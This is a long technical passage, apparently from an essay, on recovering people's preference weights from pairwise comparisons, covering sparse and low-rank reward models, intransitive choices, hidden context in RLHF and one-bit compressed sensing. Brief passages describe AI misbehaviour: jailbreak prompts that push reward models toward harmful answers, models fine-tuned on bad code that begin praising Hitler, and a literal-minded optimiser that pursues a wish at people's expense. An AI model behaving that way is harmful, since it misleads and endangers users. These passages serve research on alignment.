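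Assuming shared structure also doesn't guarantee success. PAL, a rival method that describes each person as a blend of prototypes, reached 70.8% on people in the PRISM training data but only 59.0% on new people.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead places the shared structure in the changes that personalisation makes to a reward model's parameters. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) keeps the weighted sum of basic scores but also learns a good starting point for the weights, so a few answers are enough to adjust them. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions in all such models, and a good fit with a small number doesn't show that people's preferences have no others.

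### Do the dimensions belong to people or to answers?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for preference dimensions in 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each pair, they subtracted a reward model's internal features for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The two reward models they used have 2,048 and 4,096 features, and the same numbers of components. Each component can score answers by itself. They combined the first 100, giving more weight to those that did well on a handful of new comparisons.

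On a test covering five attributes, including humour and scientific rigour, five of these new comparisons per attribute raised the smaller model's accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%. As the low-dimensional view predicts, some components mixed attributes, with one doing best on both user-friendliness and humour and another on both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

But 100 random directions, weighted with the same five comparisons, reached 84.8%, achieving nearly three quarters of the improvement. With the larger model, the better of two sets of random directions achieved about a third of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having many directions and a few comparisons for weighting them.

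The components also contain little information about what people prefer. They would be the same if every annotator had made the opposite choice every time. In the notation used so far, chosen minus rejected is yx, and principal component analysis works with products of the entries of yx, where y cancels because y² = 1. Luo and colleagues also assume that the differences average to zero, which they can ensure by subtracting the mean. But that mean is the averaging estimate of w from the previous section, so subtracting it removes the signal that the simplest estimator relies on.

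Their mathematical argument for a link with preference training doesn't solve this problem. It works only if one of its constants is positive, but the logistic curve gives −1/4, and with that value the only solution is a weight vector of zeros.

The components mostly describe how chatbot answers differ, as represented by a network that had already been trained on preferences. The "users" in the test are attributes, not people. The results show that the 100 directions are useful for expressing preferences, but they don't measure how many dimensions people differ along.

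In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used named categories. They took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and asked GPT-4o to explain each choice. GPT-4o then grouped the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that occurred in at least 1% of the comparisons. These 21 cover over 89% of the distinct reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

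To check the explanations, 50 people each judged why somebody else had chosen one answer over the other in 20 comparisons. They selected GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. The explanations are therefore plausible to people, although the raters were explaining choices they hadn't made.

Vodrahalli and colleagues call their set of categories "low-rank", but they didn't compute a rank. They also didn't group the comparisons by person, so the 89% is a share of reasons, not of the variation between individuals. The count of 21 depends on the 1% cut-off. The categories are also broad, with clarity alone combining 474 of the original reasons. Somebody who cares only about clarity has one nonzero weight in the short list and perhaps hundreds in the long one, so sparsity again depends on the chosen attributes.

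### When a few answers reveal nothing

Pooling answers from many people doesn't always help. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies the ideal-point model, assuming that everyone measures the distance to their favourite point in the same, unknown way. A d × d matrix M determines how much each attribute, and each pair of attributes, counts towards the distance. For d = 1,000, M contains 500,500 separate numbers, and each person's favourite point adds another 1,000. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and Vinayak, 2022) had shown that the comparisons needed to learn M can be divided among many people, as long as each person still answers on the order of d of them.

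Wang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in general. If each person gives d or fewer answers and the options have no special structure, the data contain no information about M, even with infinitely many people who report exact numbers instead of choices.

The proof is a counting argument. Each report is the sum of a term that depends on M and a term that is linear in d numbers specific to the person. A person who gives at most d reports provides at most d equations for these d unknowns, so if we replace M with any other valid matrix, there is always another favourite point that compensates exactly for the change. Adding more such people doesn't help identify M, because each one adds at least as many unknowns as reports.

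If all options lie in an r-dimensional subspace, however, r + 1 exact reports from each of r(r + 1)/2 people can be enough to determine all distances within it. For r = 10, that is 11 reports from each of 55 people, regardless of how large d is. To recover all of M, the analyst repeats this for enough different subspaces and combines the results. When Wang and colleagues simulated yes-or-no answers with d = 10 and options on 80 different lines, two comparisons per person were enough to give good estimates of M.

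The comparisons can't fully recover people's favourite points. They reveal at most a stand-in for each point within the subspace, which predicts choices between options there but not elsewhere. Here the options share a few dimensions, whereas in *LoRe* the people do. Without some such structure, or sparse weights, ten answers from a new user reveal little about that user's preferences.

### Populations of a few types

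A population made of a few types is a special case of a low-dimensional one. If each of T types has its own preference vector, these vectors span at most T dimensions. The reverse doesn't hold, because people who blend two profiles in every proportion span only two dimensions but form infinitely many types. Assuming a few types makes learning easier. If six types are already known, as few as three consistent answers could identify a person's type, with no weights left to estimate.

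In *Inferring Sparse Preference Lists from Partial Information*, Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2020) again treat types as complete rankings and look for the fewest that reproduce the data. One dataset comes from an American Psychological Association election in which 5,738 members ranked all five candidates. Farias and colleagues used only the share of voters who put each candidate in each position, a table of 25 numbers. Six rankings reproduced the table with an average relative error below 7.5% and gave the same winner as the full ballots.

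Yet the real ballots contained all 120 possible rankings, and seventeen would be enough to reproduce any such table exactly, whatever the voters think.

Such a model can still support good decisions. In a second test, with data on ten kinds of sushi, Farias and colleagues used a few types to choose which kinds a restaurant should offer. On average, their selections would have earned at most 3.3% less revenue than the best selection.

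### Does value learning need a bottleneck?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the much bolder claim that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. On this account, inconsistent values are a hopeful sign, because lossy compression would produce them. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

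The numbers come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a machine that watches an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and that then tries to perform about as well. They prove that the following number of demonstrations, m, is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the tolerated shortfall in total reward and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count, roughly 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives these values:

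| Discount factor | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Going from 1,000 dimensions to ten saves a factor of 177, which the post rounds to about 200. Its author concludes that "we are doomed" if complex values take at least 20 billion samples to learn.

But the theorem shows only that this many demonstrations are sufficient, not that they are necessary. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a similar guarantee in which the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k, without the extra factor of k. They believe that their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. This improvement is possible because each demonstration provides information about all k features at once, and because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so small errors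 on many features can't add up to a large one. With their formula, going from 1,000 features to ten reduces the number of demonstrations by less than half.

The figure of 20 billion also depends on a misreading of ε. The post describes 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but Abbeel and Ng measure ε on the scale of the total reward, which can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which reduces 21 billion to 2.1 million. Syed and Schapire's formula, with its other error terms set to zero, gives about 19,000, compared with 11,000 for ten features.

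The bound also applies to demonstrations rather than comparisons, and success means performing as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward. In one experiment, the algorithm imitated several driving styles in a simulator from two minutes of demonstration of each.

The number of dimensions matters more for comparisons. Without sparsity, the lower bounds in the previous section grow in proportion to d, so they would be about 100 times lower for a known ten-dimensional space than for 1,000 dimensions. This supports the post's claim that low dimension helps, but not the claim that learning requires it. A population's preferences could span all 1,000 dimensions and still be easy to learn if each person cared about only ten attributes. Values with few dimensions need not be simple either, since a single direction can represent a complex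 concept, as one reply to the post objects.

The author also proposes testing whether predictions of people's choices improve quickly at first and then level off as they answer more value-related comparisons. For k dimensions, this elbow should come between k log k and k² comparisons, up to constants. With ten dimensions, 10 ln 10 is about 23 and 10² is 100, so the author's estimate of about 150 depends on a constant that the author doesn't derive.

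Such an elbow probably would not appear. In the easiest case, the analyst already knows the ten-dimensional space, the differences are Gaussian and people answer without noise. The averaging estimator then correctly predicts about 84% of a person's new comparisons after 50 answers, 89% after 100, 92% after 200 and 94% after 400. Each doubling improves accuracy less than the one before, with no abrupt change at 150.

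If an elbow did appear, it would be hard to interpret. Accuracy also levels off as it approaches the limit set by people's inconsistency, whatever the number of dimensions. A person with ten nonzero weights out of 1,000 could also produce an elbow, once there are enough answers to identify those ten attributes.

A more direct test would be to fit models with different numbers of shared dimensions to many people's answers and find the number beyond which predictions for new people stop improving. Luo and colleagues did something similar with their components, and accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100. The post cites their work as evidence that values are low-dimensional, but their components are dimensions of chatbot answers, and 100 is ten times the number in the post's example.

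## The view that values have many parts or no fixed form

The sparse view and the low-dimensional view both assume that each person has a preference vector w with a short description. One objection is that human values have so many separate parts that every short description leaves out something important. Another is that people work out their preferences while answering, so there is no fixed w to find.

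### How long is a description of human values?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't process language, so the user specifies that she should be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she could still fall from a window and break her neck. The wish is in effect a preference vector with a single nonzero weight, on distance. The user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody can predict which of these values a wish will depend on.

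Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. It holds that any program that specifies good outcomes without learning anything further from people must be long. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, which don't seem to reduce to one another. For example, a little more freedom often makes people happier, so a weak happiness maximiser might promote it, but a powerful one would produce vast numbers of brains set to maximum happiness.

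Arbital also argues that we should expect human values to have no short description because most strings can't be compressed. It says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by ten bytes. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the true share is below 1 in 10²⁴. But this applies to randomly chosen strings, and nobody has shown that human values resemble one.

If values took 1,000 bytes to specify, learning them from scratch would take at least 8,000 comparisons, because 1,000 bytes are 8,000 bits and each answer provides at most one bit. A preference vector with 1,000 unrelated weights, each stored in one byte, would also take 1,000 bytes. The preferences of the 10-sparse person in the running example take only about 20 bytes, with 78 bits to specify which 10 weights are nonzero and 80 bits for their values.

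### One direction for a complicated concept

When researchers fine-tuned language models to write bad code, the models also began to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. Often only one or a few directions in a model's internal representation controlled the change. In the discussion of the bottleneck argument, one commenter took this as evidence that values have few dimensions. Another replied that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The number is informative only to a listener who already has the concept.

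The first commenter agreed that the direction only places things on a scale, while the concept itself is spread over the weights that the direction activates. The commenter put an upper limit on the concept's size by pointing out that models of about eight gigabytes contain a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else they encode. That limit is eight million times Arbital's illustrative 1,000 bytes, so it hardly narrows the range.

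The elephant argument refutes the inference that values must have a short description if they depend on few directions, but it also suggests a reply for the sparse view. A full description of someone's values defines the relevant concepts and specifies which ones the person cares about and how much. A language model learns the definitions from text, so the comparisons only have to supply the rest. If the model has a list of 65,536 features and a person cares about ten, identifying those ten takes 138 bits, however complicated each feature is.

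Frankena's list fits this picture surprisingly well. It has 18 groups of items, and if each were one attribute among 1,000, k log(d/k) would be about 72, compared with 46 for ten attributes. More of the complexity lies in what "friendship" or "beauty" means than in the number of items. But the list ends with "etc.", so 18 is not an upper limit.

The 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes a related case about GPT-4, which could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person. The post concludes that the complexity of value shows only that AI systems must learn values, because programmers can't write them down. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 explaining that his essay is about what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand or predict. A model only has to understand human values to supply the list of attributes for estimating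 preferences from comparisons.

The reply does require the model's concepts to match the person's. Arbital describes an AI that tries to learn what "worthwhile happiness" means. The AI first proposes tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each time, the human has to add a condition that didn't follow from the earlier answers. If a model's happiness feature gives a simulated friendship the same score as a real one, changing the feature's weight won't distinguish them. The analyst needs another feature that separates the two, and comparisons in which they differ.

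### When attributes interact

Arbital also claims that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95%. Its example is an AI that understands everything about a good life except that somebody must be conscious to experience it. Consciousness acts as a multiplier here, because the other goods are worth nothing without it. A weighted sum can't express this, since enough beauty and friendship could make up for the missing consciousness. *But exactly how complex and fragile* calls the combination of complexity and fragility the traditional argument for expecting AI alignment to be hard.

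A simpler case comes from Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. They asked people to choose between a riskier and a safer gamble in each of these pairs:

| Pair | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 |
| 2 | 95% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 95% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 |

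Suppose the attributes are the probability, the larger prize and the smaller prize. Subtracting the safer gamble's attributes from the riskier one's gives (0, 3, −2) in both pairs, so any fixed w gives the same choice, riskier or safer, in both. But someone who maximises average winnings takes the safer gamble in the first pair ($3.30 against $1.55) and the riskier one in the second ($6.95 against $4.20).

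An analyst can handle this by adding products of attributes, such as probability times prize, to the list, which makes the utility a weighted sum again. With 1,000 attributes, there are 499,500 products of two different attributes, so the list grows to 500,500 entries. If ten nonzero weights are still enough, k log(d/k) rises only from 46 to 108, about 2.4-fold. Adding products of three attributes increases the list to 167 million entries and k log(d/k) to 3.6 times its original value.

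However, ten weights may no longer be enough. If ten attributes all interact with each other, their 45 pairwise products bring the number of nonzero weights to 55, and k log(d/k) rises about 11-fold.

The products also make the data less informative. Suppose two yes-or-no attributes are independent and each occurs in half of all answers. Their product has a correlation of 0.58 with each of them, and such correlations make it harder to satisfy the condition under which the L1 penalty achieves its fast rate. If each attribute occurs in only 10% of answers, both occur together in 1%, so two independently chosen answers differ in the product about 2% of the time. Only about ten of 500 comparisons would then give direct information about the product's weight. The theorems for Gaussian differences don't cover lists that include products, because a product depends on its factors.

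Some interactions can't be detected from the data. In comparisons between ordinary human lives, somebody is always conscious, so "friendship" and "friendship times consciousness" have identical values in every pair. No number of these comparisons can distinguish the two, and the L1 penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight. Arbital similarly warns that labelled data may leave some of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous.

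### Preferences formed while answering

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began experiments that suggest people don't simply look up their preferences. Participants choose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a large prize, for example a 90% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $50. They also say how much each bet is worth to them. Many people choose the bet they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the large prize.

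No single preference vector explains both answers. People seem to weigh the probability more when choosing and the prize more when naming a price. An analyst who collects only choices can still estimate the weights people use for choosing, and may predict further choices well. But those weights don't describe what people value in every setting.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) develop this into a general criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference is just an ordering of two options, which people construct from their reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates each option under several separate concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. This would be the model with a fixed w if the second step always used the same weighted sum,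 but they think that the weighing depends on the context and sometimes can't be completed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. A person may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. If forced to choose, this person might pick either, and the Bradley-Terry model would record a total near zero, as if the two were equally good. If they really were, a clear improvement to one country should make the person prefer it. Someone who can't compare them may remain undecided even after the improvement, and the model can represent this only as noise. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

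Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating concepts such as novelty and helpfulness as observable features. Judging whether a paper is novel requires comparing it with a whole field, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. This is a weaker objection to sparse recovery, because the theorems allow complex attributes as long as the analyst can compute them for every option, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate many such concepts. Weights that change with the context are a more serious problem, because then there are many preference vectors to recover.

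### Can preferences be circular?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which some people's choices fitted no ranking at all. He used five gambles:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 29% | 33% | 38% | 42% | 46% |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Suppose a person ignores small differences in probability and takes the larger prize. This person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the gap in probability between A and E is too large to ignore, so the person picks E.

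This rule considers only one attribute at a time, yet no preference vector, sparse or not, reproduces it. The difference vector between A and E is the sum of the four difference vectors between neighbours, so its total is the sum of their totals. If all four favour the larger prize, the sum must too. Adding products or other attributes of the individual gambles doesn't help, because the same argument applies.

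Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose answers looked most circular. He showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other questions. Four of them appeared to show the predicted circular preferences among A, C and E. In another, unselected group, 13 of 36 people met a more lenient standard. Three replications, which did not all use the same method, found rates of 33%, 36% and 52%.

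Other researchers disputed these results. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recount in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found only one statistically significant violation of transitivity. A later Bayesian reanalysis supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues consider both tests flawed, because changing preferences can look circular even if they are consistent at every moment.

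They illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers an adviser two of three meeting places. The adviser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She always chooses the place closest to where she is teaching that day, and she teaches in three different buildings, so her choices on any one day are consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of data from groups of participants against a mixture of consistent rankings. Only four deviated significantly at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about five.

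On this account the adviser is rational, but no single w can describe her choices over the whole week, because no assignment of scores can reproduce them. An analyst has to know the day, or at least allow for several preference vectors, to describe her correctly.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez measured how common circular preferences are with Tversky's gambles. They tested 417 students with the original prizes and 327 with prizes a hundred times larger. Everyone saw each pair twice, and the researchers estimated how often people made mistakes from how often their answers changed. They concluded that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second truly had circular preferences among gambles A, C and E. When they replaced numerical probabilities with pie charts, the rate rose slightly but stayed low. Even among the few apparently circular participants, most showed interactions between probability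 and prize, which contradicts Tversky's rule.

Circles are much more common with options designed to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with equal chances. All three pay $5 on average, but A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, as does B against C and C against A. Somebody who picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. With their own lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna found that circles could be the most common pattern, even after they allowed for random errors.

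A fixed w therefore seems a reasonable approximation for many ordinary choices, at least with respect to circularity. But people whose preferences aren't circular may still use different weights in different contexts.

### Pooling people who differ

Current methods for training language models on preferences treat those preferences as "homogeneous and static", according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). Even if each person's preferences are fixed and sparse, pooling everyone's answers can produce a signal that is not sparse.

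Suppose 100 people each care equally about ten attributes and no two people share any, so together they care about all 1,000 attributes. If the differences between the compared options are Gaussian and the answers are noise-free, the averaging estimator converges to a multiple of the average preference vector, which has 1,000 equal weights. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers gives the same direction. That direction is 84 degrees from each person's own vector, so even with unlimited data the pooled model correctly predicts only 53% of each person's comparisons.

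If the analyst instead records who gave each answer, 500 answers per person, or 50,000 in total, are usually enough for about 95% agreement. Looking for a few shared dimensions wouldn't help, because the group's preferences span 100 dimensions.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem more generally. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had, or what day it is, as with the adviser. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can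 assign any score to any option.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and slightly dislike reading about the grant, losing 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the grant out, so the reward model learns to rank responses that mention it lower.

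One-bit measurements lose the scale of a person's weights, so people with a great deal at stake count no more than anyone else. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average-utility ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting.

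They tested the effect on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It also shows each model's accuracy on separate helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
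|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the last row estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because annotators following different instructions disagreed about it. Cautious scoring uses the bottom of that range. Compared with the standard model, this roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

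The width of these ranges can also show that some context is missing. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A low percentage can be a sign that one preference vector won't fit everybody, though it doesn't identify the missing variable.

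## Do real comparisons meet the conditions of the theorems?

Even if a person has a fixed preference vector with only ten nonzero weights, whether an analyst can recover it depends on which comparisons the person sees. Most of the guarantees assume that the differences between the two options in each comparison are Gaussian, and real options violate this in several ways. Some violations only slow learning, while others make two people with different preferences indistinguishable no matter how many comparisons they answer.

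### Attributes that are present or absent

Some attributes of an answer are binary, such as whether it names the right person or ends with a caveat, so two answers can differ in them only by −1, 0 or 1. Plan and Vershynin show that this restriction matters a great deal when the analyst sees only signs, unlike in ordinary compressed sensing, where most results hold for many kinds of random measurements.

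One counterexample to recovery uses difference vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. One person has the weights (1, 0, 0, …) and another has (1, 1/2, 0, …), so their totals for a difference vector x are x₁ and x₁ + x₂/2. The term x₂/2 is too small to change the sign, so the two people answer every comparison identically. Yet their weight vectors are 27 degrees apart, and under Gaussian differences they would disagree on about 15% of comparisons. *One-Bit Compressed Sensing with Non-Gaussian Measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) gives a starker version. Weights of (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2) also produce the same answers, although one person likes the second attribute and the other dislikes it.

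Real pairs are less extreme, because two options often tie on an attribute. Movva and colleagues describe pairs of chatbot answers with 32 learned features, of which only about four, on average, are active in a pair. When two options tie on the first attribute, the second attribute decides the choice, and these choices tell apart all the people in these examples.

Ties don't solve the problem. The table compares two people with weights (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.3) on every possible difference except complete ties and reversed signs. It also gives each person's probability of picking the second option under the Bradley-Terry model with noise level 1.

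| Difference | Total for (1, 0.6) | Total for (1, 0.3) | Probability for (1, 0.6) | Probability for (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 83% | 79% |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 65% | 57% |
| (1, −1) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 60% | 67% |

All the totals are positive, so without noise these two people never disagree. Their answers show only that both weights are positive and that the first is larger.

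Other attributes can help tell the two people apart. If a third attribute has the same weight as the second, the analyst can offer the first attribute against the other two together. The total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for one person and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the other, so they choose differently. An attribute with finely graded values helps even more. Suppose both people also have a weight of −0.2 for every ten words of length. To get the second attribute, one of them accepts up to 30 extra words and the other only 15. If the option with that attribute is 20 words longer, one person chooses it and the other doesn't.

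Ai and colleagues prove that only extremely sparse vectors cause this problem. If no single weight dominates, the total is a sum of many small contributions and behaves almost like a Gaussian variable. Their bound on the squared error has one term that shrinks as answers accumulate and a second that doesn't. When the differences are ±1 and w has length 1, the second term is a constant times the square root of the largest weight.

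Ten attributes are few enough for the permanent part to matter. With ten equal weights of 0.32, it is 0.56 times an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, reducing this part to 0.1 would take at least 10,000 nonzero weights, ten times the number of attributes in the running example. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people with few nonzero weights, whom sparse recovery is supposed to help most.

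The bound is probably too pessimistic. With ten equal weights and random differences of ±1, the averaging estimator still converges to the right direction, because all ten attributes affect the answers in the same way. *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations*, by Genzel and Stollenwerk (2020), contains a similar error term for a much wider class of measurements. The size of that term depends on how the differences vary and on the rule that turns a total into an answer, so changing the rule can make it smaller.

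### Random thresholds

So far, the answer has flipped when the total crosses zero. A dither is a known random shift of this threshold:

y = sign(⟨x, w⟩ + τ)

The analyst draws a new τ for every comparison, for example uniformly between −λ and λ, and records it. If a shopper is choosing between two phones, the analyst could discount one of them by a random amount.

Suppose τ is uniform between −2 and 2. On the difference (1, −1), the two people in the table have totals of 0.4 and 0.7, so they disagree when τ lies between −0.7 and −0.4, which happens 7.5% of the time. If their answers contain no other noise, a single comparison on which they would disagree shows which of them is answering. With 39 comparisons, the probability of getting at least one is 95%.

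Dither also reveals the scale of w, because a shift of −1 makes a total of 0.88 negative but leaves a total ten times as large positive.

The random shifts work because, for any total t between −λ and λ, the average of y over the shifts is exactly t/λ. When λ = 2 and the total is 0.88, the person chooses the second option 72% of the time, so the average answer is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. On average, the answers therefore behave like the exact numerical reports of ordinary compressed sensing. If the attributes vary independently with variance 1, the averaging estimator multiplied by λ converges to w, including its length, even if the differences are not Gaussian.

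*Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (Dirksen and Mendelson, 2018) proves that random thresholds allow recovery when attribute differences are ±1, and even when they take far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The method also tolerates some corrupted answers. For attributes without extreme values, one of its bounds requires about k log(d/k)/e³ comparisons, ignoring constants and a further logarithm. This number grows faster as the error e shrinks than the 1/e rate for Gaussian differences, but sparsity still reduces the number of comparisons needed.

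There is no obvious way to offer a discount on a chatbot answer, but people's inconsistency can partly substitute for one. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding a random, unrecorded shift to each total before taking the sign. When the difference is (1, −1), so that one option has only the first attribute and the other has only the second, the two people in the table pick the option with the first attribute 60% and 67% of the time. The analyst can therefore eventually tell them apart, but needs about 520 answers to the same question for 95% confidence, compared with 39 when the analyst controls the shifts and there is no other noise.

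The errors help only if they are more common on close calls. Suppose both people misclick on 10% of all comparisons, however clear the choice. They then pick the second option 90% of the time for every difference in the table, and the analyst still can't distinguish them. Similarly, the permanent part of Ai and colleagues' bound depends on the square root of the largest weight when random flips are equally likely on every comparison. Under logistic noise, it is proportional to the largest weight, which is smaller. For ten equal weights, the permanent part falls from 0.56 to 0.21, although each number comes with its own unspecified constant.

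An analyst who relies on human error as dither also has to know the shape of the noise curve. The averaging estimator works without the exact curve when the differences are Gaussian. But present-or-absent attributes produce only a limited number of totals, and the analyst can estimate the choice probability only at those totals. A person with weights (1, 0.6) who follows the logistic curve can have the same four probabilities as someone with weights (1, 0.55) who follows a slightly different curve, so the estimated ratio between the weights depends partly on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

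### Thresholds from a favourite point

Some preferences come with shifted thresholds of their own. In the ideal-point model, a person has a favourite point u and picks whichever option is closer to it. Let q be the first option and p the second. The person picks p if the following quantity is positive:

‖u − q‖² − ‖u − p‖² = 2⟨p − q, u⟩ − (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)

The term ‖u‖² has cancelled out. Dividing by 2 and writing x for the difference p − q gives

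y = sign(⟨x, u⟩ − τ), with τ = (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)/2

The threshold τ also equals the inner product of x with the midpoint between the two options, so each answer shows which side of the midpoint the favourite is on. Someone who prefers 150 words to 50 has a favourite length above 100 words, and if they also prefer 150 words to 250, their favourite is below 200. These two comparisons place the favourite between 100 and 200 words, whereas the linear model could show only whether the person likes longer or shorter answers.

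Massimino and Davenport note that standard results on dither don't apply directly, because τ and x depend on the same two options. They solve this by assuming the options are random draws from a bell curve. The sum and difference of two such draws are independent, so τ divided by the length of x is independent of the direction of x. Under this assumption, they prove that the number of comparisons needed to find u to within a distance e is nearly proportional to d/e.

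The options also have to be spread out on the right scale. If they all lie close to the origin, the thresholds are close to zero and give little information about how far away u is. If they are spread too widely, many midpoints are so remote that the choices are obvious in advance. Chatbot answers could easily fail this requirement. Suppose every answer has between 300 and 400 words and a person would like 50. They always pick the shorter answer, and the analyst learns only that their favourite length is below about 300.

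The number of comparisons here grows with d. Sparsity would not be a natural assumption about u, because a zero in u means that the person wants that attribute to be exactly zero, whereas a zero in w means that they don't care about it. To allow for indifference, the analyst can use the linear model with each attribute and its square. Someone with favourite levels for ten of 1,000 attributes then has at most 20 nonzero weights among 2,000, which doubles k log(d/k) from 46 to 92.

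In this longer list, a favourite level depends only on the ratio between the weight on an attribute and the weight on its square. We can therefore recover it from noise-free comparisons, even though they leave the overall scale of the weights unknown. We still can't tell from these comparisons how strongly the person feels about a departure from the favourite.

### Attributes that rise and fall together

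Longer chatbot answers tend to contain more facts, more caveats and more formatting. Such correlations can violate the restricted eigenvalue condition, on which the fast rate for the L1 penalty depends. For every error v in the estimated weights that lies mostly on k or fewer attributes, the condition requires

(1/n) Σ ⟨xᵢ, v⟩² ≥ c‖v‖²

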